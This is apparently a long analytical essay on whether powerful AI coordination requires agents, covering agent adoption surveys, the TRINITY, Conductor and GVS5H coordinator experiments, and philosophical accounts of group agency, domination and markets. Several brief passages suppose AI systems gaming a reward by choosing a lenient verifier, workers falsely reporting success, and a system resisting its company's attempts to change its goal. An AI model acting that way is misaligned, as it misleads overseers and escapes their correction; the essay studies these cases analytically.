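In 2021, when it was still respectable to doubt that anybody would want AI agents, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 20% probability that there would be no strong incentives to build the systems that worried him. Those systems would be better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, would make and carry out plans, and would understand what they could gain by acquiring power. He noted that many valuable tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, did not seem to require planning, and that specialised systems might need less of it. But he also thought companies might build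 such systems anyway, if planning was useful enough or easy enough to get as a by-product of training.

Companies have since invested heavily in agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. The survey ran in May and June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to a trade-press account, IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). Use within organisations is still patchy, with 12% of all respondents reporting scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing.

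These figures make it hard to argue that agents are not useful enough to build. They don't quite refute Carlsmith's doubt, because he had in mind far more capable systems with a sophisticated understanding of power. The survey also relies on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and it is unclear how much companies gain. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents saw some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before. That figure covers all uses of AI, so it can't show whether agents in particular pay off. Companies may also be adopting agents partly in the hope of future profits, or because their competitors are.

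Even very strong incentives would not show that power requires agency. Kokotajlo compares agents to cars, which people use for most journeys instead of conveyor belts or pneumatic tubes because cars are convenient and go almost anywhere. But a great deal of oil still travels by pipeline. Companies may likewise choose agents because they are cheaper to set up, or because the best models on sale are already trained as agents, even when a less autonomous system could have done the job. Surveys of what companies bought therefore cannot show whether they needed agents.

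The figures also cover whole products. A company that reports scaling an agent may be running a pair of models like Anthropic's, in which the model that makes the plans uses no tools. To test whether the powerful component had to be an agent, researchers would need to train a predictor and an agent with similar budgets, put each in the best available scaffold and compare them on the same long tasks. Nobody has done this for anything like LawZero's design, because the predictor is unfinished.

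## Whether a model that is not an agent can manage agents

Engineers have already put very different systems in charge of AI workers. The simplest is a script that runs every task the same way and decides nothing. TRINITY's coordinator decides which model works next and in what role. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a coordinator that also writes each worker's instructions. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, gave an ordinary language model a prompt telling it to act as manager, without training it for the job. The prompt is fixed, but the model writes the plans, so it decides far more than TRINITY's coordinator does.

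If the simpler coordinators work well and are not agents themselves, a component can probably direct agents without being one. Showing that they are not agents is harder than it sounds.

### How a selector directs larger models

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released TRINITY with researchers from two universities in December 2025. Its coordinator is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. It directs a pool of seven workers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and four open models or settings with 27 to 32 billion parameters each. According to *TRINITY*, each turn works like this:

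1. The scaffold gives the small model the user's question and everything the workers have written so far.
2. The small model processes this text and starts to write. The scaffold throws the writing away and keeps only a list of 1,024 numbers, which represents the small model's internal state near the end of the text.
3. A single layer of 10,240 weights turns that list into ten scores. Seven are for the workers and three are for the roles of Thinker, Worker and Verifier.
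4. The scaffold picks a model and a role according to the scores, adds a standard prompt for the role and sends off the question with the transcript.
5. The scaffold adds the reply to the transcript. It stops if a Verifier has accepted the answer, or after five turns.

In one example, a user asks a complicated question about depreciation, the fall in an asset's value over time. The selector first assigns a model to be Thinker, which breaks the problem into parts. On the next turn it assigns a Worker, which reads the breakdown and does the calculation. On the third turn it assigns a Verifier, which checks the answer and points out special cases. The strategy is in the Thinker's text, not in the selector's ten scores, and a Thinker may even recommend the role for the next turn.

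The researchers trained the selector by an evolutionary method instead of showing it examples of good assignments. Each round starts from the current weights and makes 32 slightly altered copies. Each copy directs 16 complete runs, so a round takes 512 runs. A run scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then averages the copies, counting those that scored well more heavily, and starts the next round from the result. Training also adjusts 9,216 numbers inside the small model, so fewer than 20,000 numbers change in total.

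The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests: programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and general reasoning (RLPR). Every worker was limited to 4,096 tokens per reply and set to reason as little as possible.

| Who assigns the work | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
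| TRINITY's selector | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.7 | 70.4 |
| The selector, without roles | 58.3 | 82.0 | 91.6 | 36.2 | 67.0 |
| The selector assigns roles, but GPT-5 does everything | 59.5 | 75.7 | 90.7 | 37.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to be coordinator | 26.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 26.8 | 53.8 |

TRINITY also beat random assignment and four earlier systems for combining models. To check whether extra computation explained its lead, the researchers gave single models five times the token limit, or five rounds to revise their answers, and TRINITY still did better. One exception was on RLPR, where Gemini scored 43.0 when it did all the work under the selector's roles, higher than the full system.

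Gemini did worse as coordinator than the small selector that replaced it, even though Gemini is vastly more capable. The text of *TRINITY* gives Gemini's average score as 64.14, but its four scores average 53.8. Both figures are below the selector's average. *TRINITY* says that Gemini struggled to keep track of what seven different workers were good at, which the selector had learned from thousands of runs. This is evidence that experience with particular workers matters more for assigning work than general intelligence does, but not that agents make bad managers, since nobody trained Gemini for the job.

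TRINITY's best-known result, 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, comes from a different set-up. After training, the selector sent LiveCodeBench problems only to the three commercial models, so the researchers could lift the token limit without retraining. The score was a record when they published it. GPT-5 alone scored 83.8%, a difference of about four problems on a test of 175 from January to April 2025. With only two turns, TRINITY scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5 alone. In 2026 a single call to Anthropic's Fable 5 scored higher, at 90.4%, in a test by Gao and colleagues, though they used 100 hard problems from the same benchmark and first corrected errors in the grading.

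Most of the ability comes from the workers, and the selector adds a few points by using them well.

### Choosing workers and writing their instructions

The Conductor, also from Sakana AI, has 7 billion parameters and does much more. It reads a question and writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in plain English, the number identifying the worker model that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that worker may see. For a programming problem about arrays, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another, which could see the first model's answer, to implement it in Python.

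Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems. It received a reward of 0 for a workflow that the scaffold couldn't read, 0.5 for a readable one that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for one that led to a right answer. Early in training it wrote sensible instructions but rarely had the result checked. Later it began to use planners, checkers and rounds of revision without being told to.

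With generous token limits, the Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 alone. On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor beat GPT-5 by only one point. Three tests that neither the Conductor nor TRINITY had trained on allow a fairer comparison of the two. Both papers report the same scores on those tests for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that the conditions were similar, although the scores for some open models differ.

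| Test | Best single model | TRINITY | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

Writing instructions therefore seems to add something that choosing workers does not. The AIME gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because that test has only 30 questions, but another experiment by Nielsen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, and it learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger one still did better on LiveCodeBench, which the researchers attributed to its better instructions. Perhaps a very small model can master choosing workers, while more intelligence keeps improving the instructions.

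The Conductor plans more than TRINITY's selector because it writes the whole workflow, but it does so before any worker starts and can't respond to a bad answer. TRINITY's selector receives each reply before it chooses again. Nielsen and colleagues later trained a version of the Conductor that can call itself as a worker, review what happened and write a new workflow. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, this version gave Claude and Gemini more of the work in the second round, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0.

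The manager in GVS5H decides more than either of these and was not trained to manage. The manager and workers are the same model, with a fresh call each time, and they communicate through shared files. The manager writes a short plan and a list of tasks, and one worker notes the main difficulties. The manager then gives the next worker a single task, and that worker rewrites the solution and the notes. If the problem has example tests that the scaffold can run, the scaffold runs them on the new solution and reports the result to the manager. This continues for up to ten rounds.

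On the 100 hard programming problems, all five models that Gao and colleagues tested in their main experiment did better with the manager than in a single call. The gains ranged from 3.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 25.6 for Qwen3.8-27B, which rose from 66.8% to 92.4%. Output tokens roughly tripled.

Some of the improvement has little to do with management. On 73 of the 100 problems, the example tests gave the manager information that the single call never had. Also, Qwen3.8-27B often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, once repeating the same phrase 7,743 times, and dividing the work into short calls prevents that. Neither explanation accounts for all of the improvement, because an earlier version without the tests raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 88 to 95 in a single pass. That version did not improve Kimi K3's score when Kimi K3 was allowed to reason, and in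 one condition it lowered a smaller Qwen model's score from 35 to 27. In one of the smaller model's failures, the team found the right shortcut, rejected it as too error-prone, and wrote a slower solution that also had a bug.

GVS5H shows that a model can manage without training in management, but not that a non-agent can manage, because the manager is a full language model that reads results, revises its plans and tries again.

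### When a manager helps at all

The tests behind these results have an important limitation. A model can answer an MMLU question or a mathematics problem in one pass, without finding anything out from the world. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call a task agentic only if interaction substantially improves the best possible result, that is, if

(best score with interaction − best score in one pass) / best score with interaction

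exceeds some threshold. If the best interactive system solved 60% of a set of tasks and the best single answer solved 15%, the value would be 0.75. For LiveCodeBench, TRINITY's 86.2% and GPT-5's 83.8% are only rough stand-ins for the two best scores, but they give a value of about 0.03. On this definition, TRINITY mostly showed that a selector can manage agents on work that doesn't need agents.

Kim and colleagues compared agent structures on tasks that do need interaction. They first released the study in December 2025 and later expanded it to 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They kept the tools, prompts and total computation the same. One structure was a single agent. In another, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them, which is about as close to a fixed script as a team can get. In a third, a central manager divided the task,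 checked the results and combined them. The last two columns show the change relative to the single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Script that joins answers | Central manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
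| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The manager beat the script on five of the six tasks but clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis. That task suits a team because one worker can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings. Even there, the script produced more than two thirds of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from having several workers rather than from managing them.

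A manager can make things worse, as in a Minecraft crafting task. A single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A managed team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team had the same total budget as the single agent, so the messages between its members left less of that budget for thinking.

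Kim and colleagues find that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the table only loosely, since a central manager also failed to help with web research and made results considerably worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent's success rate was below that threshold in both cases. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each combination had just 20 problems. In the same study, agents that debated as equals without a manager averaged 47.7% overall, compared with 46.3% with a manager and 46.6% for a single agent.

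The study also tested whether the manager needs to be as good as the workers. On web research, strong workers under a weak manager outperformed weak workers under a strong manager in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong workers even beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. But over a wider set of mixed teams, those with a central manager scored an average of 12.6 points lower than all-strong teams. So a weak manager usually lowers a team's performance, but by less than weak workers do. This partly supports TRINITY's principle that a coordinator need not be as capable as the models it directs.

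Every manager in the study was a language model working in a loop, and so an agent in the engineering sense. The only non-agent in charge was the script, which usually did worse. Nobody has published a test of something like TRINITY's selector on these tasks. *TRINITY* reports that its system can make plans involving tools but can't yet carry them out.

### Whether the selector is an agent

TRINITY's selector is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense, even though it writes no plan, keeps no notes and has no description of its goal. *TRINITY* defines the selector in terms of a set of states, a choice of model and role in each state, and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The selector's designers found, however, that an evolutionary method trained it better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

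The other accounts of agency disagree about it, and their verdicts vary by coordinator. These verdicts are inferred from the conditions each account sets.

| Account | TRINITY's selector | Conductor | GVS5H's manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Not through training for this job |
| Beliefs and desires (List) | Probably no | Open | Probably yes |
| Language agents (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | No; it has no written goals or plans | Doubtful; it writes plans but keeps no memory | Yes, together with its files |
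| Causal (Kenton and colleagues) | No, though its training process may be | The same, but unclear for the version that calls itself | Unclear |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Borderline | Probably yes | Yes |
| Self-sustaining systems (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No | No | No |

The selector is a borderline case under the intentional stance because a simple rule might predict its behavior as well as a goal does. The researchers found that a basic classifier could tell from the small model's internal state, with perfect accuracy, which of the four training tests a question came from. Much of the selector's behavior could therefore come from a rule such as "send programming problems to GPT-5", which would make it more like a sorting machine than a manager. But a fixed list of question types would not obviously explain why its choices also depend on what the workers have just written, or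 how it matched or beat each individual model in the pool on four tests it had never seen.

The causal account counts the selector as an agent if it would choose differently when its choices had different effects. Suppose an engineer secretly swapped two workers, so that requests for GPT-5 went to the much weaker Gemma. The selector's weights no longer change, so it would still choose GPT-5 on the first turn. It might try another model after receiving a poor reply, but nobody has tested this. The Conductor that calls itself has done something similar, moving work away from GPT-5 when GPT-5 did badly.

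The selector also fails the test of consequence-invariance that Bengio and colleagues set for their Predictor. Training keeps a set of weights because the choices it made caused other models to reach the right answer. Bengio and colleagues' argument therefore can't be used to show that the selector is disinterested. Failing the test doesn't prove that the selector has hidden goals, and it has little room for them, with fewer than 20,000 trained parameters and only a worker and a role to choose.

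TRINITY's reward comes from an answer key, so the selector gains nothing by choosing a Verifier that accepts wrong answers. Suppose a company had no answer key and rewarded the selector whenever the Verifier accepted an answer. Training would then favour choosing whichever model was the most lenient Verifier. Even such a small selector would have learned to get its work approved by choosing a lenient Verifier, without having a plan or representing anything as an examiner.

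One variant of the selector comes close to passing the test. The researchers ran all seven workers on about 7,000 questions, recorded which one did best on each, and trained a selector to predict the best worker. The selector's own choices did not affect those records. It averaged 66.1 across the four tests (59.2, 78.6, 90.6 and 36.0), while the evolved selector averaged about 70. Because the trained selector's small language model stayed frozen, the fairer comparison is with an evolved selector whose model was also frozen, which averaged 67.9. Learning from the consequences of its choices therefore added perhaps two to four points here.

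But the variant averaged almost exactly the same as sending everything to GPT-5 with the evolved selector's roles, so it may not have added much as a manager. It also learned only to choose one worker per question, not to direct a conversation over several turns. *TRINITY* estimates that labelling the best choice at every turn in the same way would take about 87 billion calls to language models. For longer work, a developer would need a way of learning from records that takes fewer calls, or would have to go back to rewarding results.

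### Routing work and setting goals

Whether any of these coordinators manages agents depends on what managing includes. Routing is deciding who works next, on what and for how long, after someone else has decided the work's purpose. Goal-setting is deciding that purpose, what counts as success and when to give up one aim for another. An ambulance dispatcher routes crews without choosing the service's aims. A director who chooses between faster responses in the city and better cover in the countryside sets goals, and may never speak to a crew.

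None of the coordinators sets goals in this sense. The user supplies the question, and the developers decided what would count as a right answer. GVS5H's manager can decide to stop, but a failed example test overrides that decision. If managing agents requires setting their final goals, these experiments provide no evidence about who or what can do it.

It would be strange to require a manager to set its own goals, since a warehouse shift supervisor manages people even though head office sets the targets. She does need to turn a target into smaller jobs and cope when something goes wrong, which lies somewhere between routing and setting goals. The Conductor and GVS5H's manager divide up the work themselves, by writing instructions for their workers. TRINITY's selector leaves that to the Thinker, and leaves judging the result to the Verifier.

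The selector can therefore act as manager only because the agents below it do part of the manager's job. This resembles Drexler's open agency model, in which planning, choosing and acting are separate roles. A non-agent can route agents, and on short problems it can do so better than a much more intelligent model with no experience of the workers. But a member of the team still has to plan, and in TRINITY a large language model does this.

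Routing arguably shapes goals too, because the selector's choice of Thinker determines whose plan the team follows. If one model tends to propose quick fixes and another thorough repairs, a selector rewarded for passing tests will come to favor whichever approach passes more of them. Over thousands of tasks, this would set a policy for the whole team, even though no step in the process involved considering what the policy should be. This influence is real, and it is a reason to watch what a selector's training rewards. Still, it seems closer to the way exams influence what schools teach than to a head teacher's decision about what children should learn.

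The workers in all these experiments were also easy to manage. They tried to do what they were asked, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their results or compete for work. Human managers spend much of their time on people whose aims differ from the organisation's. A predictor might be able to manage workers like that, since it wouldn't need to want anything itself to estimate how likely a worker's report is to be honest, but none of the experiments tested this.

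### Experiments that would settle more

The easiest useful experiment would be to compare TRINITY's selector with a script that always calls a Thinker, then a Worker, then a Verifier, and gives each role to the model that usually does it best. The published baselines include random assignment and a version without roles, but not such a script. If the script did as well as the selector, the selector would not be managing in any interesting sense.

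A more ambitious experiment would give several coordinators the same workers, equal budgets, and the same long tasks with tools, such as the command-line and software problems in Kim and colleagues' study. The coordinators would be a script, a selector trained on final success, a prompted language model, and a pure predictor. To train the predictor without 87 billion calls, researchers could record runs in which a random number generator assigned the work, then train a model to estimate from each transcript how likely the run was to succeed after each possible assignment. A few lines of code would then pick the assignment with the highest estimate. The estimates would be somewhat off because they would come from runs in which later assignments were random too, but the choices based on them would never affect the predictor's training.

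If the predictor kept up with the others on tasks lasting hundreds of steps, it would be hard to argue that whatever directs agents must be an agent. If it fell further behind as the tasks grew longer, that would support Gwern's claim that systems which learn by acting outperform those that don't.

The researchers should also change the conditions partway through. They could swap two workers without telling the coordinator, make one worker report success when it has failed, or replace the user's goal with a new one. A coordinator that has only learned which worker suits which kind of question would probably carry on as before for at least a turn or two. One that recovered quickly from all three changes would be doing much more of what people expect of a manager, and there would be better grounds for calling it an agent under accounts that test for agency by the response to changed consequences.

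## Who exercises the power when no single part is an agent

Researchers can test a selector or a script because it is a definite component, but some systems have no component in charge. Suppose a delivery company uses several programs to manage its drivers. One predicts how many parcels will arrive, and another divides them among the drivers. A third sets a target each week based on everyone's speed and cuts the hours of drivers who fall behind it. A driver who has been ill loses half her hours. None of the programs is an agent and no person looked at her case, but something has clearly had power over her.

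Perhaps the programs together form an agent. Perhaps the company has the power and the programs are its equipment. Or perhaps the explanation lies in the conditions everyone works under. Rivals would undercut the company if it kept slow drivers on full hours, and the driver can't afford to refuse the work. In that case the power may not belong to any agent.

### When a collection is an agent

Philosophers have long asked the same question about companies, churches and states. The best-known answer comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they hold that beliefs, desires and the ability to act on both are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. These conditions do not require an agent to have a single body.

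In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List applies the same test for agency to groups and AI systems. Firms and states pass it because social scientists cannot explain what they do without attributing goals to them. Workers on strike fail it because they share an aim but still act as individuals. List suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics.

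In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) looks at how a group would cope if its circumstances changed. He describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing in how they organised themselves determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these procedures survive changes of staff.

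Such procedures can't just add up the members' opinions. Suppose three AI models vote on a software update:

| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Is it both safe and useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's votes are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. Pettit uses this pattern of votes to show that a group may have to choose between following its members on every issue and being rational as a whole. Almost any procedure that decides each issue only from the members' views on that issue can have the same problem. One remedy is to check each new vote against the earlier ones and reconsider when they conflict. If the models' scaffold did this and kept the first two verdicts, it would install the update, although two of the three models voted that it was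 not both safe and useful. The decision would then belong to the system as a whole in a way that it did not belong to most of the models.

A company needs its members to go along knowingly with what it requires of them, even if their only alternative is starvation. An animal's cells don't knowingly go along with anything. Pettit says they are not agents but together make up one, which he calls organic to distinguish it from a group agent. Programs are more like cells than employees in this respect, so an arrangement of models would not be a group agent in his sense, but it could still be an agent made entirely of parts that aren't agents.

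The delivery programs probably do not amount to an agent. Pettit says that turning to follow the sun does not make a sunflower an agent, because it copes with too narrow a range of changes. If the depot flooded, the delivery programs would go on sharing out parcels that nobody could collect. The company would notice and change the programs, so the company, unlike the programs, is an agent. The coffee system has a better claim to being an agent, because it finds another supplier when one fails. Pettit also notes that when one person makes every decision for a group, the supposed group agent may really be that person with a lot of help. The same could be true of a team in which a single language model writes all the plans.

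Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They adapt Kenton and colleagues' causal definition into what they call functional agency, which has three conditions:

- The system generates actions that serve an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions lead to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relationship changes, so that it keeps or improves its performance.

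A thermostat fails the last two conditions, but a self-driving car meets them because it represents the effects of steering and braking and drives differently as conditions change. Miehling and colleagues at IBM argue that a whole can have more functional agency than its parts because memory, tools and messages supply what a single part lacks. For example, models that report their confidence could compare estimates and get better at recognising their own mistakes.

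They also describe two agents, one of which breaks up a user's task and gives the other a subgoal. Each agent alone only chooses the means to a goal it receives, but the two together also set some of the goals. The longer the chain of subgoals, the less the user's original request constrains each one. The delivery company might have asked only for parcels to arrive on time, but a subgoal several steps down the chain could be to cut a sick driver's hours, which no manager had considered doing.

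In their position paper, Miehling and colleagues support these mechanisms mostly by analogy with psychology and neuroscience. They do not measure whether any real arrangement has more functional agency than its parts. Their components are language models with tools, which they already call agents. The paper therefore makes a reasonable case that agency can grow through interaction, but doesn't show that it can arise from parts that have none. Pettit's example of cells is better evidence for that.

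### The organisations behind the system

When a company tells a driver "the algorithm cut your hours", it sounds as if nobody at the company made the decision. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, objects to this way of talking. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He thinks AI systems have none of these. Developers and users set the systems' purposes, and even a chatbot's unpredictability comes from random settings that developers chose to include. When a system fails to serve its purpose, a company adjusts it, as it would any other tool.

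Like Timaite and Castelle, Rehak concludes that calling these systems agents diverts attention from the organisations behind them. He argues that a chatbot cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth, but the company that runs it may know it, so complaints should go to the company. He also argues that AI doesn't take people's jobs, since managers decide to cut them to increase profit. In the delivery case, managers allowed a program to cut drivers' hours, and they could withdraw that permission at any time.

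The practical advice is sound, but Rehak's description of the technology is doubtful. He says internal representation is "not present at all", whereas Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of a grid from inside a language model. His conclusion doesn't depend on that description. Employers are often held responsible for what their staff do at work, even though the staff are agents. A court could likewise treat an AI system as an agent and still hold the company responsible for what it does.

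Tracing responsibility back to people can also leave some of it unassigned. List holds that people are responsible for what an AI system does only if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or helped to design it. The system may cause harm even if all of them were careful. He calls this a responsibility gap and compares it with the 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster, because the legal process focused on finding guilty individuals and did not treat the company as a responsible agent.

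List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built the system to function as a moral agent or an arrangement transfers liability for its actions to somebody else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. That seems right, since a contract can determine who pays for an accident but not who was at fault.

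However, a firm can be liable for a system that none of its staff understands well enough to correct, so responsibility is not the same as power. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that corporations and states act in ways that no individual member fully controls. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and they expect large groups of people and AI agents to be similar.

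If so, it is misleading to say that the people behind an AI system hold its power, because an organisation usually holds it. On List and Pettit's account, that organisation is itself an agent made of parts. Rehak could accept this, since he holds companies and public authorities responsible, not particular employees. The remaining disagreement is about which AI systems count as part of the organisation. A system that only follows the company's procedures is part of the company, as its payroll department is, but one that keeps working towards its goal after the company has tried to change that goal would have power of its own.

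### Domination by agents and by structures

Political philosophers call unchecked power over other people "domination". Pettit, who developed the most influential modern account, writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference can mean removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these.

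An agent can have this power without using it. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely only because he permits it, so he dominates her even if he never interferes.

Having power is therefore different from exercising it, and from only having effects, as a flood does. The employer has power over the worker all year, but exercises it only when he fires or threatens her. The delivery company likewise has power over its drivers even in a week when nobody loses hours.

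Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's account to AI and concludes that the systems themselves can dominate. She argues that people increasingly depend on AI systems for their basic liberties, the freedoms they need to function as equals in society, and that nobody can hold these systems to account because regulation is ineffective. On her view, even AI systems that look fairly innocent therefore have arbitrary power over every citizen of a digital society.

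This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Pettit's claim that a dominating agent must be aware of its power. His reason is that someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere is not really able to. The program that cuts drivers' hours has no representation of what it could do to them, so by this standard it cannot dominate them, although the company can. A more capable system might meet the condition if it represented its options and how each would affect people. Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach that socio-economic structures make possible, so she doesn't attribute it entirely to the systems.

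Other philosophers think structures can dominate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sets out an argument that Alex Gourevitch finds in the nineteenth-century labour movement. Somebody without land or tools has to work for some employer, even though no particular employer has power over her before she takes a job. If having to work for one already makes her less free, no individual dominator can explain that loss of freedom.

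William Clare Roberts finds a related argument in Marx. A master's orders can make a slave's own judgement irrelevant, and a market can do much the same to a producer, who must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. The producer cannot argue with the market either, and challenging it with a cheaper product only reinforces it.

Pettit's side replies that a complaint of domination is always a complaint against other people. Disease and bad weather limit what people can do, but they don't dominate anyone. Laws, markets and customs make domination possible, but only particular agents dominate. Rafeeq Hasan, who rejects this reply, calls it the "facilitation view". Its critics point out that markets and customs, unlike the weather, are human products that people could have made differently. This shows that a structure can be unjust, but it is less clear whether the structure also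 has power. Power in Pettit's sense is something its holder may leave unused, as when an employer decides not to fire anyone, and a market cannot decide to spare an inefficient firm.

The disagreement matters in practice for digital platforms. Suppose a small shop makes nearly all its sales through one online marketplace, which can close the shop's account or move its goods to the bottom of the search results. On Pettit's view, the marketplace dominates the shop however fairly it behaves, and the remedy is to check its power, for example by giving shops a right of appeal. A critic would add that buyers and sellers both go where the others already are, so if a court broke up the marketplace, another might soon replace it.

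The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses what the economist Yanis Varoufakis calls "algo-bosses". In some warehouses and delivery firms, programs assign work and penalise people who miss efficiency standards that the programs generate. The programs can cut workers' paid hours or dismiss them, and the workers usually have no way to contest this. The entry suggests this may be a modern case of mastery without an agent as master. For a single firm, it seems more accurate to call the firm the master, because it can switch the program off. The structural view is stronger if every firm in the trade has to use a similar program to survive. Each firm would still have power over its own workers, but none could relax the standard for long, and workers who left would face a similar program elsewhere.

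### Markets without a manager

Markets can co-ordinate large numbers of people without anyone in charge. After a frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, shops buy less and growers elsewhere plant more. A manager with authority over the whole trade might have ordered roughly the same changes.

One test of whether a market is itself an agent is whether its choices fit a single utility function, which scores every outcome so that the chooser always prefers the one with the higher score. Theorists often argue that anything whose choices don't fit such a function can be exploited through a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that would leave it worse off. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth replied that a market can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function.

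Two traders are enough to show how. Suppose Ana and Ben jointly own a stall that can sell ordinary tea, coffee or fine tea, and they change the stock only if both agree. They value the options as follows:

| | Ordinary tea | Coffee | Fine tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If the stall has ordinary tea, they will switch to fine tea, which both prefer. They will not switch from ordinary tea to coffee, because Ana objects, or from coffee to fine tea, because Ben objects. A single utility function *U* for the stall would therefore have to satisfy

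*U*(ordinary tea) ≥ *U*(coffee) ≥ *U*(fine tea) > *U*(ordinary tea),

which is impossible. But nobody can exploit the pair. They accept a change only if it suits them both, so no series of changes can bring them back to the same stock with less money.

Wentworth later argued against his own conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They pointed out that members who veto each other's preferred changes can miss gains that a contract would secure. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally likely to have ordinary tea and be offered coffee, or to have coffee and be offered fine tea, and they don't yet know which. With vetoes, they will refuse either offer. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, Ana has an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 10, so she gains 4.5 on average, and so does Ben. Once they sign, the stall behaves as if it preferred fine tea to coffee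 and coffee to ordinary tea, and a single utility function fits its choices.

How closely a market resembles a single agent depends partly on how easily its members can make binding agreements. In real markets, contracts cost money to draft and enforce, and nobody can foresee every offer. AI agents might be able to negotiate many more such agreements than people can, so a market of AI agents could behave more like a single agent than existing markets do. Even then, fitting a utility function to the market's behaviour would be only weak evidence that the market is an agent, because some utility function fits almost any behaviour.

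The frost example also shows that large-scale co-ordination does not require a shared goal, but the planning in a market happens inside the shops and farms. Growers learn from prices that coffee has become scarce, and they work out how to respond. If "directing others" in the definition of agentic power includes giving people reasons to change their plans, the market has agentic power without being an agent. If the phrase means getting others to carry out a plan, only the members of the market have that power.

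Groups of AI agents can fall somewhere between a crowd and an organisation. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had worked together through a shared message board. Sharing a message board is not enough to make its users a group agent, but they would come closer to being one if they had an accepted way of using it to decide what to do next, and if newcomers followed earlier members' decisions.

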